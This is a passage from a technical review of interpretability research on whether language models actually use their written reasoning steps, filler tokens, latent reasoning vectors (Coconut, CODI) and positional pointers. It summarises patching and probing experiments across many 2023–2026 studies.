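| CODEI/O | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| CodeReasoner | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Trained on steps, then rewarded for final answers | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner, rewarded for steps and final answers | 80.7% | 91.6% |

CodeReasoner's reinforcement learning rewarded only final answers, and its accuracy is 22 percentage points higher on final answers than on steps. The two columns count different things, so they don't directly show how often right answers followed wrong steps, but they can be used to estimate a rough minimum. If every function had the same number of printed values, and CodeReasoner got all of them wrong whenever its final answer was wrong, those functions would account for 14.4 of the 36.5 percentage points of wrong values. The other 22.1 points would come from functions with right answers,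 so at least a quarter of the values in those functions would be wrong.

Some of those values may not have affected the output, since a function can compute a variable that makes no difference for a given input. CodeReasoner may also have made mistakes because the inserted print statements were unfamiliar. But the fourth model in the table had trained on such statements and still had a gap of 18 points.

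*To Think or Not to Think* (2025) reports a seemingly more extreme result, but it is much weaker evidence than the swapped mazes, which combine useless steps with high accuracy on the task. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 44 right answers, and in those of these that depended on the first step, the model never got that step right. But only 0.44% of its answers were right, so these may have been lucky guesses.

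### Can the model answer without its steps?

The model might compute its answer separately from the written steps, so that the steps contribute nothing. This seems largely true for code. When Wang and colleagues gave StepCodeReasoner the original functions and asked for the answer without the printed values, its average score on the benchmark fell from 91.1% to 84.8%. The average also covers the reverse task of finding an input that produces a given output.

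A model may not go through the expected steps internally. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) trained three four-layer transformers only on the final answers to a multi-stage calculation, and all three were 100% accurate on 4,096 new problems. It then probed 20 places in the network for an intermediate result with 16 possible values. The best probe was right 23.8% of the time. For the part of that result that affects the answer, which has eight possible values, the best probe was right 45.5% of the time. Both scores are above chance but far too low to show that the network computes the answer from this result, although a failed probe can't rule it out.

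In the maze experiments, the model trained without traces solved only 10% of the mazes, so traces help. They could help only during training. Even a trace from the wrong maze contains examples of which cells are neighbours and how distances add up, and a model that has learned this might no longer need to write a trace. Or writing a trace could give the model extra positions at which to work on the maze, whatever it writes there.

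Replacing the written trace with one from another maze can't distinguish these explanations. The model would recompute the hidden states at those positions, and could store its work on the current maze there under the new words. Interventions on attention and hidden states give different predictions:

| Intervention | If the trace positions hold work that the model uses | If the model computes the plan without them |
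|---|---|---|
| Block attention from the trace to the maze | Fewer right plans | No change |
| Block attention from the plan to the trace | Fewer right plans | No change |
| Use the same written trace for two mazes, and patch its hidden states from one run into the other | The plan shifts towards the other maze's plan | No change |

The third test is the most specific. Blocking attention could damage the plan because the model has never run with attention blocked, but this wouldn't explain a shift towards one particular other plan. Researchers could measure the shift at the first move where the two correct plans differ. Valmeekam and colleagues' main results compare only what the models write, so they don't settle the question.

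Some models do use the words of their traces. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on questions that require combining information from several documents. The models wrote a trace, then answered with both the trace and the documents available. When the researchers replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant document, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 57.7% of its previously right answers. In 38.9% of cases it gave the inserted title instead. Deleting steps from the trace lost only 5.4%, and paraphrasing it lost less than 1%. The answer written in the trace mattered much more than the steps around it, even though the documents were still available. This result doesn't apply to a swapped maze trace, which contains no plan for the current maze that the model could copy.

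### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are tokens with no content for the task, such as dots, that researchers place between a question and its answer. They suit the third test well because the text is the same for every question. They also differ from wrong steps. The next token after a dot is usually another dot, so the model can easily predict it, but predicting it doesn't show whether the hidden state also contains part of the answer.

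*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) traces the idea to two earlier studies. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then showed that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only if their training also included written steps for the same task that the models could carry out in parallel. The need for parallel steps fits the architecture, because a dot doesn't pass on a result in words, so a later position can use an earlier result only in a higher layer. Extra dots therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add layers for sequential computation.

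More recent models benefit from filler tokens without special training. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models, on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, they raised it from 31% to 61%. When a question required adding two remembered facts, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler tokens before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model can't start computing an answer until it has processed the question.

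To see what the filler positions contained, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to hidden states below the last layer. For the questions with one fact, they subtracted each token's average probability across examples and summed the results over layers and filler positions. Among 3,239 examples that the model had answered correctly, the remembered fact was one of the top two numbers in 84.8%. The method needs no training, so it can't have learned the task itself, as a trained probe might. But it detects only information in directions that the output layer responds to.

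In successful runs on two-fact questions, the first fact appeared at the early filler positions, the second appeared later, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In failed runs, both facts were still readable but the sum was not. The model seems to have retrieved both numbers and then failed to add them, though the sum could also have been there in a form that the logit lens can't read.

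The model also used some of this information. Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and replaced the keys and values in one run with those from the other, only at the filler positions. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer outright in 13% of cases. For two-fact questions, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable produced 93% of the rise in rank from transplanting the whole filler region. The other 41 positions had a much smaller effect. The information at the filler positions therefore affects the answer, and the researchers had found most of the positions that matter with the logit lens. The low rate of complete swaps suggests that the model also draws on the question directly.

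When the model solved the systems of equations with filler tokens, intermediate values appeared across the filler positions in the same order of layers as when it answered without filler. With written steps, by contrast, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler tokens seem to give the model more room for the calculation it would otherwise do at a single position, rather than letting it reason one step at a time.

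### Filler tokens in Qwen3-235B

Filler can also help for reasons that have little to do with storing intermediate results. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. Some kinds, such as random numbers, made the model worse at multiplication when it was given no worked examples but better when it was given ten. If filler only provided extra positions for computation, the kind of filler should matter much less.

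To investigate the difference, Baherwani and colleagues used a task in which the model counts the variables in a piece of code. A list of animal names helped much more on this task than the Fibonacci numbers did. The researchers patched the hidden states from the run with animal names into the run with Fibonacci numbers, at all filler positions of one layer at a time, and measured how much accuracy recovered. They also trained linear probes to predict the correct count from the average hidden state over the filler positions, where chance accuracy was 20%.

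| Layer | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after patching | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| Probe, animal names | 20.0% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 69.3% |
| Probe, Fibonacci numbers | 20.0% | 54.0% | 53.3% | 44.7% |
| Probe, no filler | 20.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 48.0% |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. Recovery is high there partly because patching every filler position at layer 0 is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names and letting the higher layers process them. The decline in recovery between layers 30 and 70 is more informative. A patch at one layer affects only what later positions read in higher layers, so the decline suggests that the model reads the information it uses from the filler in that range. At layer 90, the count is still readable from the animal names but patching has no effect, so the model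 doesn't seem to use the count there.

Patching or probing a single position gave no meaningful result, so the information seems to be spread over the filler. Similarly, Cheng and Zhang could transfer task templates only by patching many positions at once. The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

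For multiplication, the researchers ran the first test in the table of interventions, blocking attention from the filler to everything before it. Without worked examples in the prompt, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% with attention blocked. Blocking attention cut off the filler positions' access to the numbers in the question, so they can't have held any part of the calculation. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may help by redistributing attention or by changing the answer's position in the sequence. Their suggestion concerns a gain of less than four points on one task, and doesn't apply to Brauer and colleagues' transplants, which moved the output towards a specific other answer.

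Training didn't strengthen the effect. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only its answers. Pre-caching still allowed this reward to shape the hidden states at the filler positions. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, but filler gave it no lasting advantage at test time.

### Patching from failed reasoning runs

When a model reasons in words and gets the answer wrong, its hidden states might still contain the information needed to solve the problem. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They gave each model every problem twice, asking it once to reason step by step and once to give only the final number. Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% correctly with reasoning and 8.7% without,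 and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 89.2% and 19.8%.

The researchers then took the hidden state of one token from the reasoning run, put it into the same layer of the other run at the last token of the prompt, and let the model continue writing. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and every second layer. In Llama, at least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the 211 on which the original reasoning had failed.

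That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a problem counts as a success if even one of its patches leads to the right answer, and a trace of 200 tokens gives more than 3,000 patches. On problems with failed reasoning, an average of 12.6% of patches led to the right answer, with a median of 8.1%. When a random problem with correct reasoning was compared to a random one with failed reasoning, the problem with correct reasoning had the higher share of successful patches 82% of the time.

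As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each hidden state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the right answer, so most successes depended on something in the hidden state, though not necessarily the solution. The patched model could write up to 400 tokens, so the patch may simply have overridden the instruction to give only a number, letting the model solve the problem from scratch.

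The outputs fit this explanation. After a patch, Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave a number almost immediately, close to its 8.7% without any patch. Hidden states from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked better than later ones, although the model had done little of the written calculation by then. When Llama had enough room to write, patching from the best single token and layer in that quarter solved up to 80% of the problems.

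In one failed run, the model had to work out how long 720 grams of food would last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. It did not multiply by three and answered six days. The successful patch came from the word "need", the thirteenth token of the reasoning. The model then wrote a new calculation that included all three cats and gave two days. This shows that the model could solve the problem on another attempt, but not that the failed run had already computed the answer.

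Only patches that produce the answer immediately can avoid this objection, and they are so rare that chance is a serious alternative explanation. In one case, the model had to work out the cost of birthday candles, and a patch made it answer "12" at once. The right answer was 12 dollars, but 12 was also the age of one of the children in the question. A better control would patch in hidden states from the reasoning on a different problem. If those worked equally well, the patches would be transferring the instruction to reason rather than information about the solution.

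## Intermediate results held in continuous vectors

When a model reasons in writing, it converts a hidden state into a single token at every position. Latent reasoning models instead take the hidden state as their next input and write nothing until they reach the answer. These hidden states, called latent vectors, have no correct token, so token accuracy doesn't measure what they contain.

### How Coconut and CODI work

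Most studies of latent reasoning use either Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought; Hao et al., 2024) or CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation; Shen et al., 2025). *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes how both produce an answer.

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the latent reasoning.
2. It uses the last layer's hidden state at the current position as the input at the next position, in place of a token's embedding. Coconut uses the state unchanged, while CODI first passes it through a small trained network.
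3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, six in most of the experiments below.
4. After a closing marker, it writes the answer in ordinary tokens.

Feeding the last layer's hidden state back in as input lets it affect later positions, which it can't do in an ordinary transformer. Each latent vector has already passed through all the layers when it enters them again, so the model can carry out a longer chain of dependent calculations, which filler tokens don't allow.

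Coconut's training starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps, then replaces those steps with latent vectors in stages until no written steps remain. The model has no target tokens to predict where the latent vectors are, so it learns to produce the vectors only from the loss on the remaining text.

CODI trains one network in two modes at once. It acts as a teacher when it writes out its steps and as a student when it uses latent vectors. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, give the loss as the sum of three terms:

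| Term | Where it applies | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Written steps and answer | Predicted and true tokens |
| Student | Answer after the latent vectors | Predicted and true tokens |
| Distillation | The token just before the answer | The student's and the teacher's hidden states |

The distillation term adds up the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's hidden states. It treats the teacher's state as a constant, so it moves the student's state towards the teacher's and not the reverse.

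None of the three terms has a target at a latent position, so training shapes the latent vectors only through their effect on later positions, as with answer-only loss. Nothing requires any latent vector to match a written step. But the teacher and student share their parameters, so learning to write intermediate results could also teach the network to compute them in its latent vectors.

### CODI on three-step arithmetic

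Six researchers examined this possibility in a short project that they described in a forum post. They used a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B and 1,000 arithmetic problems, which they made by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each current member recruits 2 people. The solution takes three steps:

3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

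8 + 16 = 24

The researchers applied the output layer to the hidden states at the latent positions. The first intermediate value, 8, appeared at the third of the six latent vectors, and the second, 16, at the fifth. Across all the problems, the two correct intermediate values had high probability at these positions even when the model's final answer was wrong. The final answer didn't appear in the latent vectors, which the researchers attribute to training traces that left out the last step.

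To test whether the model used these values, they replaced one latent vector at a time with an average of the vectors at the same position in other problems.

| Source of the average | Third or fifth vector replaced | Another vector replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the same intermediate values | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy unchanged |
| Problems with different intermediate values | Accuracy falls | Accuracy unchanged |

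The third and fifth vectors are therefore interchangeable between problems that share the intermediate values, and the model depends on those vectors holding the correct values.

Because a fall in accuracy could mean only that the wrong vector disrupted the model, the researchers replaced the fifth vector with an average for a different value and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In the team problem, replacing 16 with 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than with a random vector or no replacement. This also worked when the average came from other templates, so the vector doesn't depend on the wording of one problem.

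The model did not often switch to the predicted answer, though. The question still contained the original numbers, and the researchers had found signs that the model partly computes the intermediate values and the answer while reading it. To remove this information, they averaged the question's hidden states over 50 versions with different numbers, which preserved the template but not the numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Averaged vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while vectors with different values didn't help.

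This is good evidence that the model uses intermediate values from its latent vectors, and that little else in those vectors matters for these problems. The evidence comes from one small model and from problems with exactly two intermediate values. CODI's training on written steps may also make its vectors unusually easy to read.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found readable solutions in a wider range of problems. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B on school mathematics, then searched the ten most probable tokens at each latent position for the numbers in a known solution. The numbers had to appear in a possible order, but could also come from the question. The search found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right and 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. It found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8% of the time, even with five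 attempts per problem.

Another test was to change single numbers in the question and check whether the decoded intermediate results changed accordingly. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, every step passed all three of its checks for 67% of the correct answers. The latent vectors therefore change with the question as the intermediate results of a calculation would, but this test doesn't show that the answer depends on them.

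### Where step-by-step computation breaks down

Longer calculations give a different picture. Liang and Pan trained small CODI models, with three layers and six latent vectors, to apply this rule repeatedly:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 7, 4 and 3, the states are 7, 29 and 38, so the answer is 38. Computing it takes two updates, or hops, and the only intermediate result is s₂ = 29.

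On two-hop problems, linear probes could read s₂ almost perfectly from all six latent vectors. The researchers then changed x₂ and patched in hidden states from the original run. Patching the opening marker after the second layer always restored the answer. Patching the first latent vector restored it about 80% of the time, and patching the second did so about 70% of the time in the earlier layers. Patching any of the other four never restored it. A probe could therefore read s₂ from four vectors that were not enough to determine the answer.

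When the researchers changed the last input, x₃, patching the latent vectors never restored the answer, but patching the position just before the answer did. The network seems to compute s₂ early in the latent reasoning and combine it with x₃ at the end.

With three hops, most of the trained models formed s₂ and then s₃, but some showed only s₃. With four or more hops, only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two, could be read reliably. This was still true at 31 hops. Varying the number of latent vectors between 1 and 20 made little difference, so a shortage of them doesn't fully explain the missing states.

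Liang and Pan attribute the change to a shortcut in the task. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives a result that depends only on the remainder of the previous state when divided by 5. This reduces 50 possible states to 5. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way, so the last few inputs often nearly determine the answer. With a prime modulus, no input loses information, and the whole history matters. Their accuracy results mostly fit this explanation:

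| Modulus | Written steps | CODI | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 46 (2 × 23) | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 48 (2⁴ × 3) | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 (2 × 5²) | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

Modulus 46 isn't prime, but it is almost as hard as a prime modulus, because a network that tracks the state modulo 46 must also track it modulo 23, and that part loses information only when the input is 23. The shortcut can't explain every difference, since even the model with written steps reached only 28.7% at modulus 43.

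With prime moduli, the last intermediate state could no longer be read from the latent vectors either. CODI therefore seems to compute step by step only on short problems, and it does well on longer ones only if the task lets it ignore most of the history.

Removing the distillation term did not change which states were readable on the 31-hop task. Removing the teacher's loss as well made the pattern disappear. In this setting, training the same network to write its steps matters more than aligning the hidden states before the answer.

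### Logic questions answered without latent vectors

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut explores several lines of reasoning at once when it answers logic questions. Each problem in ProsQA, one of their datasets, contains rules of the form "every A is a B" and a question about which category something belongs to.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models need latent vectors for such questions by inserting the closing marker early, which cuts the latent reasoning short. On ProsQA and a similar dataset called PrOntoQA, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no latent vectors as with all six. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning tokens. On school mathematics, Coconut and CODI did need some of their latent vectors.

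The GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer directly. To find the source of this advantage, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each network to answer in all three ways, directly, with written steps and with latent vectors. On the logic questions, direct answers were as accurate as Coconut's latent reasoning and within 0.4 percentage points of CODI's. The advantage therefore came from training on worked solutions, not from computing with latent vectors at test time.

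In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, then tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each model answered using either its own reasoning for the question or reasoning swapped in from another question.

| Model | Written steps, own | Written steps, swapped | Latent vectors, own | Latent vectors, swapped |
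|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Swapping the latent vectors still changed 8% to 23% of the answers, so the vectors had some influence, but that influence rarely helped the models find the right answer. Small perturbations gave a similar result. When Zhang and colleagues altered the reasoning to change how the models responded to harmful requests, they succeeded in 12% to 58% of cases with written steps and 0% to 10% with latent vectors.

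They conclude that latent vectors are placeholders and that the models don't use them for step-by-step reasoning. The swaps don't support such a broad conclusion. The models had learned latent reasoning only on PrOntoQA, so there was little reason to expect their latent vectors to hold anything about an exam question, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's smaller models hardly needed latent vectors even on PrOntoQA.

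### Latent vectors for images

Some models that answer questions about images also reason with latent vectors. These vectors have their own targets, unlike those in Coconut and CODI, but the targets are vectors rather than tokens. The training data include a helper image for each question, often a crop of the relevant region. A vision encoder converts the helper image into target vectors, and an extra term in the loss pulls the model's latent vectors towards them.

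*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves et al., 2026) tested four such models by replacing their latent vectors with noise, zeros or vectors from an unrelated image, or by skipping them. For each model on each of two benchmarks, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two percentage points of normal.

Using several replacements was important because some lowered scores for unrelated reasons. On a third dataset, replacing the latent vectors with zeros reduced the score of one version of a model called Monet from 76% to 41%. Skipping the vectors gave 78%, so the model didn't need the information in them. Supplying the correct vectors from the helper image gave only 77%.

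Everything in a crop is already in the full image, so a model has little to gain from using the crop. To test this explanation, Viveiros and colleagues retrained a model called LanteRn with the relevant region masked in the main image but intact in the helper image, and compared it with a version trained on unmasked images.

| Latent vectors supplied at test time | Unmasked images | Masked images |
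|---|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 79% | 75% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |

The model learned to use the latent vectors when they contained information it couldn't get elsewhere.

Learning to produce useful vectors was a separate problem. On puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, the helper image showed the rotation, which is hard to work out from the main image. The model reached 86% accuracy with the correct latent vectors but only 33% with those it generated itself, compared with 25% for guessing. The vectors it generated were very similar for different puzzles. LanteRn receives the correct latent vectors as context during training but has to rely on its own during generation, the same mismatch that teacher forcing creates in ordinary language models.

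### Intermediate values in control models

Latent reasoning may not have produced the intermediate values, even where they are readable. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues compared GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI with control models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026). One control had the same training stages as Coconut but received learned tokens at the latent positions instead of hidden states from earlier positions.

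On school mathematics, the researchers could read correct intermediate values from this control more often than from CODI, even though the control solved fewer problems. On ProsQA, the control's probability also gradually concentrated on the categories that lead to the answer, a pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search. Neither pattern therefore requires feeding hidden states back.

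Aswal and colleagues argue that researchers should treat latent vectors as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and use controls and interventions to establish how a model works. This is a sound objection to claims based only on reading the vectors, but it doesn't show that CODI ignores its intermediate values. The control's extra positions resemble filler tokens, where Brauer and colleagues found intermediate values that affected the answer.

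The same study found clear causal effects when the researchers removed all the latent positions at test time:

| Model | Mathematics, intact | Mathematics, removed | ProsQA, intact | ProsQA, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Control with learned tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |

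Aswal and colleagues found the same contrast between mathematics and ProsQA when they patched hidden states. They ran each model on a different question and replaced the hidden states at all the latent positions with those from the original run. On mathematics, this moved the outputs of Coconut and CODI further towards the original ones than patching the question did, but it had almost no effect on ProsQA.

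### How far the results can be reconciled

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of task. Aswal and colleagues, as well as Dilgren and Wiegreffe, found that the same methods depended on their latent vectors for arithmetic but not for logic questions. The forum study found a similar pattern in one network trained to answer both directly and with latent vectors. Using the vectors raised accuracy from 36.7% to 41.6% on GSM8K and from 67.8% to 83.3% on another set of arithmetic problems, but made no difference on commonsense questions.

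Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar difference by setting one latent vector at a time to zero. In several Coconut and CODI models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K, depending on the vector, but mostly fewer than 10% on commonsense questions. This comparison is less clean because zeroing a vector can more easily change a free-form number than a choice from a short list.

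The masked images suggest that training does little to make a model use latent vectors when it can get the answer from the question in a single pass, which may explain these differences. This would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that stronger underlying models changed their answers less often, since such models can do more in one pass. But no study has tested this by making the same problem progressively harder to solve in one pass while holding everything else constant. Each model in Aswal and colleagues' experiments also trained on only one task, so the difference between tasks may partly reflect differences in training.

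The studies also used different interventions. A model can do well without its latent vectors and still respond to their content if it has a second way to compute the result, as CODI seems to have in the forum study. Coconut is another possible case. On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues found that removing the latent vectors hardly affected Coconut, but amplifying the directions to which its loss was most sensitive changed more answers than amplifying random directions. Some of these edits made the chosen component up to 100 times larger, so they may show only how the model responds to extreme vectors.

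The Coconut model with mixed training stages did better at mathematics without its latent vectors, and the choice of task doesn't explain why. Its training often returned to other stages, including ones with more written steps, so without latent vectors it may have gone back to writing out its steps. Its accuracy of 39.1% was close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write out its steps. If so, removing the latent vectors changed the model's method as well as the information available to it.

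## Information carried by position rather than by content

A hidden state can hold a pointer to an item's position in the text, such as "the second name" or "the third slot", rather than the item itself. A later attention step uses the pointer to fetch the item. Until then, searching that hidden state for the item finds nothing, even though the pointer and the text together determine the answer. Similarly, applying the output layer to a latent vector can reveal an intermediate result such as 16 only if the vector represents that number.

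### How a pointer works

Take two prompts with the same structure:

- Prompt A: "Rosa has the map, Omar has the key. Who has the key?"
- Prompt B: "Lena has the cup, Hugo has the pen. Who has the pen?"

Suppose a network answers such questions in two stages. It works out that the question is about the second pair and stores "second" at the last position. In a higher layer, it attends to the second pair and copies the name. Between these stages, the usual tests would give these results:

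| Test on the last position's hidden state | Result |
|---|---|
| Apply the output layer in prompt A | No sign of "Omar" |
| Train a probe to read the name, over many prompts | No better than chance |
| Patch the state from prompt A into prompt B | The answer is still "Hugo" |
| Change A's question to "Who has the map?" and patch that state into prompt B | The answer changes to "Lena" |

Patching from A into B changes nothing because both states contain the same pointer, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the state. With the changed question, the patch changes the answer to "Lena", which doesn't appear in prompt A. A researcher who measured only whether the output moved towards "Rosa" would miss this effect.

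GPT-2 small uses a pointer to a name's position when it completes sentences about Mary and John. The blog post *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* describes how part of the model's circuit carries whether the correct name came first or second. Researchers can patch this information between sentence templates, even if the names have different token positions in each. Choosing between the first and second name takes one bit, while specifying one of 1,000 names takes about ten.

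### Where positional codes come from

The output of attention is a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Designers therefore usually give transformers information about position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Many later models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position. If q is the vector at position m that selects what to attend to, and k is the vector at position n that it is compared with, then

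score = (Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk)

where Rₘ is the rotation for position m. The score depends on the distance between the positions but not on where the pair stands in the text. Rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream, so a model that stores a positional code there has to build it through attention.

Transformers can learn position information even without positional encodings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) trained probes to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023. The probes did no better than a random baseline at the start of the network but succeeded within four layers. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) notes that language model developers knew before the current large models that deep models could do without encodings.

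The information comes from the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If attention gives equal weight to n independent vectors of variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. Later positions average more vectors, so their variance is smaller. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) proposes this drop in variance as the source of the signal. Its probes could recover position even from an untrained transformer with random input vectors. Position is therefore a poor test of whether a network has learned something, unless the researcher also probes an untrained network.

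*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) points to a second signal, the similarity between hidden states. Under the same equal weighting, nearby positions average almost the same tokens, so their states are alike. If the input vectors are also orthogonal and of equal length, the cosine similarity between positions m and n is √(m/n), where m < n. This gives 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, and 0.5 for positions 4 and 16.

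Zuo and colleagues trained small transformers without positional encodings on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. They checked whether, of two earlier positions, the one closer to the current position had the more similar state. It did about half the time in the embeddings, 80% to 95% of the time after one layer, and 76% to 85% of the time in the last layer, depending on the task. Ordering positions by variance in the last layer worked 43% to 85% of the time. Zuo and colleagues doubt that similarity and variance fully explain how the models solved these tasks.

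In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned to favour both ends of the sequence when the training data did. A model without encodings learned only the preference for the beginning. The attention rule may therefore supply a bias towards early positions rather than a full positional code. Zuo and colleagues' digit-reversal task requires exact positions throughout the input, so the rule must supply more than this bias, although their inputs had only about 9 to 22 tokens.

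None of these codes directly gives the position of a word, because a word can consist of several tokens. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* tested whether GPT-2 small also tracks word order by giving it seven random words of one to three tokens each. A linear probe on an early layer could often identify which word a token belonged to, even among tokens at the same token position. It worked well for the first few words and much less well for later ones.

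The author spent only a few hours on the experiment and didn't record the probe's overall accuracy. The probe may also have used a cue other than counting. A token that begins with a space and ends a word must be a one-token word, and when words are shorter, more of them come before a given token position. The author didn't test whether the model uses the directions the probe found.

### A circuit that works on slots

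*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) traces a whole computation on positions in a small transformer. Each prompt assigns colours to symbols and shows how a function rearranges those colours. For example, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" produces pink, blue, pink. The model then has to apply S to a new question. If A means red, the correct output for "A S B" is blue, red, blue.

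The circuit does this in three steps.

1. It marks each colour in the example with the slot of its symbol. In "B S D", B is in slot 1 and D in slot 3, so pink, blue, pink becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. It marks the colours with their slots in the question. In "A S B", red has slot 1 and blue has slot 3.
3. For each output, it takes the next slot from the pattern 3, 1, 3 and fetches the colour that has this slot in the question.

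Two layers produce the output. In the lower layer, an attention head attends to the first colour in the example, pink, and copies its slot number, 3. In the upper layer, another head uses the 3 to find the answer, blue. Between these layers, the hidden state holds what the model needs to find the answer, but someone trying to read a colour from it would have no reason to find blue, and any colour they did find might well be pink.

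Tang and colleagues tested the slot numbers by swapping those of A and B in the question while keeping the pattern from the example fixed. The upper head's attention moved from red to blue, as predicted, and random shuffles of the positions didn't cause this shift. The scores of the swapped colours rose and those of the correct ones fell, but accuracy dropped only from 94% to 76%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads that perform the same function in parallel.

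The researchers also trained linear probes to identify the function from the hidden states, but the probes did no better than chance at any position. The model seems to treat a function as a pattern of slots to follow rather than representing it separately. This method is narrow, since accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, as in "S A B". A somewhat larger model developed a similar circuit, but nobody has shown that large language models use one.

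### How models bind names to facts

Large language models use a related code to track which facts belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds one label, which they call a binding ID, to the hidden states of "Alice" and "France" and a different one to those of "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label.

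If a label is a vector added to the content, the state of the country in pair k is

state = content + bₖ

Subtracting the average state of many countries in pair 1 from the average state of many countries in pair 2 cancels the content and leaves b₂ − b₁, the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the state of the country in pair 1 and subtracting it from the state of the country in pair 2 should swap their labels without changing the countries. Feng and Steinhardt did this for the labels of both countries and people in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters.

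| Labels swapped | Accuracy, question about person 1 | Accuracy, question about person 2 |
|---|---|---|
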